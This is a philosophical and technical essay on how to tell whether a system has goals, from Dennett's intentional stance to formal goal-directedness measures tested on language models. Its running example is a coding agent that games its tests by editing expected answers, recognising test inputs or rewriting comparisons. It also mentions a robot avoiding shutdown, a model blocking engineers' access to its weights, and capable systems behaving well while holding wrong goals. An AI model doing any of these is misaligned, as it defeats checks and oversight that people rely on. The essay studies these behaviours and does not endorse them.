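Dennett also admits that explanations of this kind leave something out. He predicts that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He would predict the same of any Martians he could talk to, so we learn nothing from the prediction about how mathematicians multiply. He calls such explanations loans of intelligence. The theorist assumes that the system is rational, and repays the loan by finding a mechanism that makes it behave rationally. A programmer takes out such a loan when she assumes that her coding agent wants its tests to pass and correctly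 predicts that it will edit them. Her success does not confirm any particular account of how the network works.

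## When a system really has a goal and when it is only described as having one

The programmer's correct prediction also doesn't settle whether her coding agent really has the goal of passing its tests, or whether talk of goals is just a convenient summary of what it does. Dennett thinks it is hopeless to try to separate systems that really have beliefs and desires from those that are merely useful to treat as if they did. But his definition of a believer then seems to apply to almost anything, and he and his critics have proposed several conditions that would narrow it.

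### Predictions we could not make otherwise

Dennett raises a hard case for his own account, the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose it believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with this belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. We have predicted its behaviour correctly from the intentional stance, so it seems to be an intentional system.

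Dennett replies that we learn nothing new from the prediction, because we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was and chose a belief and a desire to fit. By assuming that a person, an animal or a chess computer has beliefs and desires, we can often find out things that we have no other practical way of learning.

This excludes the lectern but not lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so he could protect Dennett's water pump by making a better path more obvious to it. The advice was useful, though few of us think lightning has goals. A physicist could do without the electrician's way of talking, but that doesn't settle the case, because Nozick's Martians could do without it for people too. We therefore need some feature of the system itself that makes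 talk of goals appropriate.

### What a thermostat lacks

We could say that a thermostat turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. Dennett, half in jest, grants it about six beliefs, but he thinks even these are too specific, because nothing in the device has to do with heat in particular. Connected to different parts, it could control the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train. At most it believes that something is too far in one direction or the other, and that a certain output will correct this.

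Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye to recognise shivering people and an ear so that they can tell it they are cold. He adds some knowledge of geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can work out that it is probably somewhere cold. It also chooses the boiler's fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. With each addition, more things can cause the device's inner states, and those states affect more of what it does. Eventually we can't imagine any other job the device could do without being rebuilt, and Dennett is then prepared to say that it has beliefs about heat and about this room.

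One might object that a key fits only one lock yet has no goals, so fitting a particular environment can't be enough for having one. Dennett can answer that the system must also respond when its environment changes. If we moved the improved thermostat to a different house, it would detect the change and adjust its behavior, whereas a key doesn't change when it is put in the wrong lock. He admits that there is no exact point at which a thermostat becomes a believer, and he counts even the simplest thermostat as a minimal case of one, which many readers will find too generous.

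### Behaviour that no single mechanism unites

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) thinks that Dennett can exclude the thermostat from the systems that have goals by adopting a stricter rule. Under this rule, which Bennett calls the unity condition, we may ascribe goals and beliefs to a system only when they group together episodes that have nothing else in common. This grouping is his reason for not always preferring chemical explanations of what an animal does, even though they are deeper and more precise than explanations by its wants.

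He describes a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so a desire for food adds nothing to the explanation. A fox, by contrast, may dig, wait beside a hole, follow a scent or give chase, and many different sights, sounds and smells can prompt it. All that these situations have in common is that the fox could do something in them to get food, and its movements are alike only in being likely to get it. Knowing this, we can predict that the fox will go after a rabbit, even if we can't say how.

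Animals also make mistakes, such as snapping at a piece of bark that looks like a fly. Bennett therefore requires only that the situation seem to the animal's senses like one in which it could get food, and that the animal move in a way that would probably get it food in such a situation.

The same condition can help us decide which goal an animal has. A monkey that gives a warning call may want the others to believe that a leopard is nearby, or may only want them to climb a tree. If all its calls tend to send the others up trees, the simpler goal is enough to explain them. We need the more complex goal only if the monkey also calls when the others could use the information in another way.

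A thermostat fails the condition, since "it closes the switch when the temperature falls below the setting" covers all its behaviour. A trained network could meet the condition or fail it. A coding agent that changes the expected answers whenever a certain error message appears, and does nothing else to get tests to pass, is like the sea creature. But suppose the agent changes the expected answers in one session, makes the program recognise the test inputs in another, and rewrites the comparison in a third so that every answer counts as correct. The errors and commands differ each time, but the episodes are alike in that each command was a way of getting the tests to pass.

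The network's weights are a mechanism common to all these episodes, but they also produce everything else the agent does, so they don't distinguish these episodes from the rest of its behaviour. A harder case would be an internal signal that researchers found to be active exactly when the agent was working to get tests to pass. But if any unifying mechanism ruled out a goal, finding the neurons responsible for a fox's hunger would show that the fox never wanted food. Bennett's examples suggest a better reading, on which a mechanism rules out a goal only when it links one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement. A signal that many kinds of stimulus can trigger and that can lead to many kinds of action may be what having the goal consists in.

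### Patterns as short descriptions

The Martians don't need to group our actions by goal, but Dennett thought they would miss a real pattern if they didn't. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he explains what makes a pattern real. His simplest example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. Random noise then changes some of the dots.

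Sending the picture dot by dot, with a 1 for each black dot and a 0 for each white one, takes 900 bits and works for any picture. Someone who has noticed the bars can instead send the rule for drawing them, followed by corrections. Suppose the rule takes 50 bits and the number *k* of changed dots takes 10. We could then list the position of each changed dot in 10 bits, which is enough for 900 positions because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Or we could number every possible set of *k* dots and send the number of the right set, which takes about log₂ C(900, *k*) bits, where C(900, *k*) is how many such sets there are.

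| Dots changed | Dot by dot | Rule and list of positions | Rule and number of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 900 bits | 150 bits | 130 bits |
| 90 (10%) | 900 bits | 960 bits | 478 bits |
| 225 (25%) | 900 bits | 2,310 bits | 785 bits |
| 450 (50%) | 900 bits | 4,560 bits | 955 bits |

With 90 dots changed, the second method of correction shows that the bars are still worth mentioning, though someone who knew only the first might conclude otherwise. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot version, whether or not anyone can find that description. When noise has changed half the dots, mentioning the bars no longer helps shorten the description. Noise has the same effect on ordinary image files. Geometry Matters reproduces six checkerboards by Tyler Millhouse, each 65 kilobytes, which compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and finally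 65 kilobytes as the noise increases.

This also gives us a better reason for excluding the lectern. Saying that it stays put is simpler than attributing a belief and a desire to it and then inferring that it will stay put.

Dennett moves from dots to minds with John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict the whole grid perfectly, as the Martians can predict us. In principle, someone could use about ten trillion cells to build a computer out of moving shapes on the grid and have it play chess against itself. The rule would still predict everything, but there would also be a chess player to find. Someone who recognised it could predict what the grid would do next by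 thinking of a good move for White, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

Patterns of this kind can conflict. In Dennett's example, Brown and Jones each predict what a woman called Ella will do by attributing beliefs and desires to her, and both expect some errors. Their predictions are equally accurate overall, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones that she won't. If she does, Jones can dismiss his mistake as noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them described her real beliefs and desires. He grants that a close look at her last moments would have favoured Brown, but says that both men had agreed to ignore such details for the sake of simpler predictions. He thereby seems to concede that Jones got something wrong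 about Ella.

Millhouse (2021) proposes a more realist test, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system really has the pattern, a short program should be enough to translate its physical states into the terms of the interpretation. The test would count against an interpretation that needed a new ad hoc assumption to explain each movement.

### The look-up table

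Dennett made similar pictures of bars in two ways, by adding noise to sharp bars and by repeatedly sharpening a blurred picture. He thinks it can be reasonable to ignore this difference and describe both pictures simply as bars. The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that we can't ignore what produces a pattern of behavior when judging whether a system is intelligent.

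Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. When someone types a remark, it finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but it only matches and copies. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it. He doesn't require the processing to be like ours, and he would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked on quite different principles.

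A coding agent of this kind would have a table that stores a command for every possible record of a session. It could get tests to pass in as many different ways as the original agent, so it would satisfy Bennett's condition. But the people who filled in the table, not the agent, would have worked out what each command would achieve.

Dennett's remarks about complexity suggest a reply. Suppose a person has only a thousand things to say at each turn. After thirty turns there are 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could build the table. If Dennett is right that a finite brain could not learn so much without inner representations, anything we can predict from the intentional stance across a wide range of situations will in practice have a suitable inner structure.

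This doesn't refute Block, who is asking what intelligence is and so needs the table only to be conceivable. But it explains why flexible behaviour is such good evidence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects even Block's conceptual claim, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processes. That is hard to reconcile with Block's assumption that the machine answers as an intelligent person would. Small look-up tables, however, are possible. A coding agent may have memorised solutions to familiar problems, so we learn more about its goals by giving it new problems.

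### Original and derived intentionality

The look-up table seems to have only the goals of the people who made it. The philosopher John Searle thinks this is true of every artefact. An encyclopedia, for example, is about things only because people write and use it. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes how this view extends to machines. The encyclopedia is still a tool if we put it into a computer that answers questions, and a chess computer tries to beat us only because we built it to. On this view, machines have derived intentionality, while our own thoughts have original intentionality, which does not come from anyone else.

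Dennett's counterexample begins with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and enters a state he calls Q whenever it accepts a coin. The Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 have the same weight, size and metal as quarters, so they also put the machine into Q. In the United States, accepting a balboa is a mistake. But if someone in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts balboas, then accepting a balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

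Searle and his allies can agree with all this, since they think a drinks machine only has the purposes we give it. They deny that people are like this. Dennett responds with a thought experiment in which you want to live to see the year 2401 and must sleep in a capsule until then. You build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and move out of danger for four centuries. You can't foresee what it will meet, so it has to work out for itself what to do. On Searle's view, its goals are still only derived from yours. But Dennett thinks we are in the same position as the robot, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes, so if derived goals aren't real, we have no real goals either.

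Bennett objects that people ascribed wants to one another for centuries before anyone had heard of natural selection. He thinks an animal's goals depend on how it behaves, or would behave, in different environments, not on how it came to be that way. This seems right, and if origins don't settle whether an animal has goals, the fact that someone designed the robot doesn't show that it has none. Searle would have to point to something the robot lacks now. The drinks machine does lack something, because, like the simple thermostat, it would go on doing the same thing wherever we put it, accepting the same coins, whereas the robot would detect that it had been moved and look for energy somewhere else.

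### Irrational people and remote-controlled puppets

Stich thinks Dennett's account goes wrong even about people, because it ascribes to them only the beliefs and desires they ought to have. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change, we assume he is bad at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Smith knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he wants the bar at the checkout and eats it. A strict reading of Dennett implies that he doesn't want it, because he ought not to.

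Dennett sometimes answers that evolution has made us mostly rational. Stich replies that natural selection can favour false beliefs. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids all similar food will be wrong about many harmless foods, but it may live longer. Dennett's other answer is that we start with an ideally rational agent and correct the description as we learn about a person's weaknesses. He was reluctant to build a permitted amount of error into the theory itself, and compared doing so to a rule that a chess game is legal if it contains no more than *k* illegal moves. But this second answer seems good enough for the boy and for Smith, just as we can say that a beginner wants to win at chess even though he keeps losing his queen.

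Stich has a more serious objection. Dennett admitted that we would change our minds about some apparent people if we discovered that they were puppets controlled remotely by Martians. Stich points out that the puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before, so if such predictability were enough to make something a believer, the discovery should make no difference. Dennett could reply that the real believer is a larger system that includes the Martians, but he could say this only after looking at what produces the puppets' movements.

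### Explanations we cannot do without

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, agrees with Dennett about how to look for agents but not about what makes something an agent. If we can't explain a system adequately without treating it as an agent, List takes this as evidence that it really is one, but not as what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability. Physicists similarly believe in gravity because assuming that it exists lets them explain so much.

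List's account handles the puppets and the look-up table better than Dennett's definition does. Both would seem to be agents until we looked inside, but evidence can mislead. List also excludes the thermostat and, unlike Dennett, the chess computer, because we can describe a chess computer as a device that goes from each position to a fixed next position, without mentioning goals or choices. We have no workable way to describe people without talking about what they want, and List thinks the same may be true of a sufficiently complex AI system.

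But we can describe any program, including a language model whose outputs involve no random choice, as a fixed rule for getting from one state to the next. If the existence of such a rule is enough to rule out agency, no program of this kind is an agent. If the rule also has to be one we can use, a strong chess program should count as an agent, because its opponents can't predict its moves by following the code. List could reply that a chess program's rule is short and easy to state, but then the chess program and the language model differ only in degree. He also notes a possible objection to his treatment of chess, which is that the rule may mention the goal after all, because it picks the next position that scores best on the program's measure of a good position.

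A system may lack goals even if attributing them is our only practical way to predict it. We may rely on them because we know little about how the system works, as the electrician's talk of lightning did. The argument that a system really has goals is stronger when we know its mechanism and can still learn something from its goals that we can't learn from a list of its parts, such as what it would do if we blocked its usual route.

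### Triangles and robots

People readily see purposes where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box with a door. When they asked 34 people to describe it, only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. It also describes a study in which people judged scenes of humans interacting with robots. Belief in spirits in nature made East Asian participants more likely to attribute thought to the robots, but made Western participants more likely to attribute emotion. These differences came from the viewers, so they are not evidence about the robots.

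Our readiness to see purposes may have evolved because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. If so, we would often see purposes even in situations where doing so was usually wrong. Block mentions a program of about two hundred lines that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. It picked out words such as "father" and printed a stock reply. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

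A viewer of the film might predict the next scene correctly, because the film-makers had a story in mind. But the small triangle would follow the same path wherever they drew the door, even if that path went through the wall.

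## Defining and measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

The movements of Heider and Simmel's small triangle can be described as an escape or as a sequence of positions. Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists have tried to calculate how goal-directed a system is, rather than rely on our readiness to see purposes. Most of them start from Dennett's intentional stance. They ask how well a goal predicts what a system does, or how its behaviour would change if the same goal required it to act differently.

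### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description of one system. A device description is a rule that gives an output for each input. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best step towards it. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

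Each probability on the right is an average, either over all the rules a device might follow or over all the goals an agent might have. A set of rules that could fit almost any behaviour gives each one a low probability, so it gets little support from fitting the behaviour that occurred. For example, a list of the weights in the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo would be very long, but the description "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a device or as an agent.

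In their experiment, a triangle moves around a walled grid that contains four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle responds only to what is in the square in front of it and to its own last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ possible rules. Described as an agent, the triangle wants to reach one of the balloons. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable on the agent description as on the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was better by a factor of more than a hundred million. The agent description was still better for a clumsy route to the blue balloon that took 66 steps instead of 36. For a route that headed for one balloon and then another, the device description was better until they allowed for agents that change goals.

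A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classified as a device. All four goals in the calculation were balloons, so the result shows only that a simple rule predicts the path better than a desire for a balloon does. The calculation did not test whether the triangle could be described as wanting to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective and depends on what the observer already knows. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) points out that they tested the method only in small grids, and tries a related one in more complex environments.

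### Systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock as an example against Orseau and colleagues, since judged only by what it does, the rock is perfectly suited to the goal of stopping the water. The paper also objects that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, no description in terms of goals can be shorter than the choice itself.

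Their example of an agent is a mouse in the middle of three squares, on ice. It ends up on the side it chooses 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time, a mouse that wants the cheese should choose left in order to end up on the right, whereas a mouse that only has a habit of choosing right would keep choosing right.

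This is like Sehon's question about where Josephine would have gone if she had thought her shoes were in the kitchen. The mouse's behaviour, like Josephine's, depends on what it has been able to find out. The experimenters must change the ice for many trials so that the mouse can learn, because even a mouse that wants the cheese can't adapt to a change it doesn't know about.

An ordinary thermostat is not an agent under this definition, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reward the same way. The training process adapts to a change in the environment, but the trained system usually doesn't, because training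 has fixed its policy (its rule for choosing actions).

A language model's weights are also normally fixed after training, but the model can still meet the definition, at least for changes it can read about and understand. For example, if a coding agent reads that a certain command now deletes files instead of copying them, it can stop using the command in the same session.

### Intended effects and side effects

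An agent may foresee some effects of its action without aiming at them. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, imagine Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. On their first, simplest definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome by an action if some other action would be just as good for the agent if that other action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

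The definition also covers the means to a goal. A robot that fetches coffee must get the beans, work the machine and avoid being switched off before it finishes. If any of these were certain to happen without its help, the robot could skip that step, so by this definition it intends all of them.

People sometimes act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and would keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if she got them without giving, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it. The set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she will also receive if she gives.

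This definition gives an answer Davidson would reject in the case of his poisoner, whose two motives were each sufficient. If Charles were going to be spared pain anyway, the man would still poison him to be rid of him, and the reverse is also true. Leaving Charles alone would be just as good only if both outcomes were going to happen anyway, so on this definition the man intends both. But in the case as described, his pity played no part. The definition picks out the outcomes that make the action worth choosing, given what the man wants, and these may include more than the reason he acted on. It doesn't help with Davidson's climber either, because it assumes we already know which events are the agent's decisions, and the question there was whether loosening his grip was one.

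We can't usually inspect what an artificial agent wants, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test. They make the outcome certain and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin, normally at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. An agent trained with coins in many places no longer ran to the end in the same test, so it did intend to get the coin.

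They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already said "banana", but not if he had said "apple". In another conversation, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make an explosive. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have inferred from the added sentence what the instructions were for, or given more weight to avoiding harm because of it. In either case, the sentence did more than make the outcome certain. This is a general difficulty in testing language models, since any sentence stating that an outcome is certain may also convey something else.

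### How much better than a guess

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. A system is goal-directed, on their account, to the extent that we predict its choices better by supposing it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness. We can work it out for a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other:

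1. Choose the decision to study, which is the mouse's move, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a value. Here cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1.
2. For each level of success the mouse could have, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and how well it pursues it.
3. Of all these model mice, pick the one that best predicts the real mouse.
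4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the real mouse's choices, and subtract the logarithm of the probability that a uniform guess would give them.

In step 2, the model mouse goes towards the cheese with probability

P(towards) = e^β ÷ (e^β + e^−β)

The number β measures how reliably it pursues the cheese. When β is 0 the model mouse moves at random, and as β grows it almost always goes for the cheese. When β is negative, it tends to go the wrong way. With n options, the score for one decision is

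score = the maximum over β of the average of [log P(choice) − log(1/n)]

and the scores for several decisions add up. If the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model does so too, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69. With logarithms to base 2, the average log probability is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72. A uniform guess gives −1, so the score is 0.28 bits.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best β | Average log₂ probability | Score in bits |
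|---|---|---|---|
| Always | ∞ | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| Never | −∞ | 0 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so in their units a mouse that is always right scores 0.69 and one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always gets it (last two rows). They defend this convention by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's record is to be an accident, and they note that we could give the avoiding mouse a negative score instead.

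The choice of sign matters for the coding agent. Suppose it can again repair, edit or stop, and always edits. Guessing gives each option a probability of 1/3, so the highest possible score is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Both repairing and editing would make the tests pass, so the goal of passing the tests predicts editing with a probability of 1/2, and the agent scores 0.58 bits for it. The agent scores 1.58 bits for the goal of passing the tests with as little effort as possible, since only editing achieves that. If the sign is left out, it also scores 1.58 bits for the goal of leaving the test files alone, because it always does the one thing that defeats this goal. With the negative sign, that score becomes −1.58 bits.

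Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, and a system scores 0 for any goal that its choices can't affect. Easy goals yield low scores, since success at something easy is weak evidence of trying. MacDermott and colleagues confirmed this in a grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without going over a cliff. As they added goal squares, the score of the best policy fell. For cases where we don't know the goal, they also computed the highest score over a class of utility functions. This maximum stayed high, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so seemed to want those in particular.

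The score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the highest score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards producing its own text. The score also applies only to the situations in which we observed the system. If the coin in CoinRun is always at the end of the level, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that heads for the end will score the same. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, could separate true goals from goals that merely coincide with them.

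### Different goals behind the same choices

Changing the environment doesn't help if we also don't know how rational the system is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into choices. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The mouse's behaviour, for instance, fits either of these pairs:

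| Goal | How the mouse chooses | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | Takes the best option for its goal | Goes left | Goes right |
| Avoiding the cheese | Takes the worst option for its goal | Goes left | Goes right |

Both pairs of goal and planner will predict the same moves, however many mazes we try. Other pairs explain the moves by the planner alone or the goal alone. The mouse may want nothing and have a planner that sends it towards cheese whatever its goal. Or it may have a perfect planner and want only to make exactly the moves it makes.

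Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these alternatives. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. The reversed pair is about as simple as the original, because we can get it by adding two minus signs. The other two pairs are about as short as a pair can be. Any pair that produces the behaviour also describes it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour, and these two consist of that description and a few extra instructions. A plausible account of a human being, with ordinary desires and particular biases, will be longer. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the plausible account is very short, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it holds for any reasonable language.

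Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about rationality that no observation of behaviour can supply. People clearly share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about who is being irrational. When Stich's Smith eats the chocolate that will give him hives, nobody concludes that he wants hives and is acting rationally to get them. Dennett's rule that we should start by treating a system as rational is an assumption of this kind, and he supported it by appealing to natural selection and design. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem excludes such evidence, because it assumes that we know everything an agent does but not how the agent came about. For a trained machine, we can similarly ask what its training rewarded.

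As Dennett's lectern example showed, we can also adjust a system's beliefs to fit its behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo make this point mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024). They combine a system's supposed goal and beliefs in an imaginary environment where it tries to succeed at least once. Every system's behaviour is ideal in at least one such environment. If the behaviour involves no chance, there is even an environment in which it is the only ideal behaviour, because any departure from it would make success impossible. They give the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). So we can't test whether something is an agent just by asking whether its behaviour would be ideal for some goal and some beliefs.

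They also find that the beliefs we infer from ideal behaviour may not match the evidence. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step but can't tell whether it did. If it succeeded, only action A would bring a second success, and if it failed, only action B would bring a first. The system wants to succeed at least once, so it should always choose B. An observer who assumed it was aiming to succeed on the second step would conclude that the system was certain its first step had failed, although that step had probably succeeded.

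McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't determine which interpretations are useful, which was Dennett's main concern. They suspect that the answer involves limits on what real systems can remember and compute. Their mathematics also can't distinguish the belief that there are seven biscuits in a jar from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. People can hold the first belief without the second, and the difference may show up in their delays and mistakes.

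### What language models could do and what they do

If a language model fails at a task, it may lack the ability or it may not be trying hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by first measuring what the model can do on the parts of a task. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its abilities towards the goal it has been given:

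goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high on average. A model could build one of 18 cm if it used its abilities fully, but it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully.

The tasks involve three, four or five imaginary blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

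- **Information gathering:** the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10%.
- **Cognitive effort:** the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- **Plan and execute:** the model also has to build these two towers step by step. At each step there is a 20% chance that its action changes to a random one, and a 20% chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia appears.
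- **Combined task:** the model has to do all this without knowing the heights in advance.

To find out what a model could achieve in the first task, Everitt and colleagues asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of this size to the true heights and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks.

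No model was fully goal-directed on every task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough that it may have been due to chance. The most common fault was measuring too little. All the models took fewer measurements per block when building a tower than when their only task was to estimate a height. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, and three of the readings were 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 cm. Measurement errors were about a centimetre, so these readings were too close together to identify the tallest of the three blocks. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead without taking any.

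The length of the larger task doesn't fully explain this. The Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task themselves. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of what it could do.

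A model may score low because it has a different goal, rather than because it has none. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained these models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring repeatedly. People also balance the task they are given against saving effort. The score therefore measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. A coding agent that edited the tests to save effort might score low on repairing the program while pursuing its own goal very efficiently.

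The eight models are now old, and models that reason at length before answering were difficult to test because they often invented the environment's replies. More recent work combines behaviour with other evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at a task becomes weaker evidence of a system's goals as systems become more capable, since behaving well may be useful to a system with the wrong goals.

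### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no method of this kind measures an objective property of a system. Several of their examples are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse. In one, the grid has no cheese, so no action is better than another for getting cheese, and wandering at random looks the same as searching. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

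MacDermott and colleagues' definition gives a system a score of 0 for a goal it can't affect. This already deals with the stone, as Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede, and with the missing cheese. They object that if 0 is also the highest score available, every behaviour is equally goal-directed. But the score measures evidence in bits, so 0 means that these trials give no evidence either way. Rajcic and Søgaard think the black hole case depends on how we set up the model, since the two directions might lead to different states with the same utility. Even then, if both moves have the same utility, a goal-seeking model can do no better than guess, so the score is again 0.

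The mouse without cheese reveals a limitation, however. It may be searching as hard as it can, like von Wright's man who runs for a train that has already left, and still score 0. To tell whether it is searching, we would have to put some cheese in the grid and see whether the mouse changes direction, which is the kind of test Kenton and colleagues propose.

The objection about how finely we describe goals is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or only claim it for later. In a grid with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same moves and get the same score. Further trials can separate some of them, such as offering the mouse cream cheese or a yellow block of wood. But we can always describe a goal more finely than our trials can test, and none of the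 definitions specifies how fine the description should be. If a language model blocked engineers' access to its own weights, we could ask similar questions about what it was trying to prevent. The objection may be less damaging than it seems, because there may be no fact about whether a mouse wants cheese in general or just this cheese. If there isn't, we should not expect a measure to find one.

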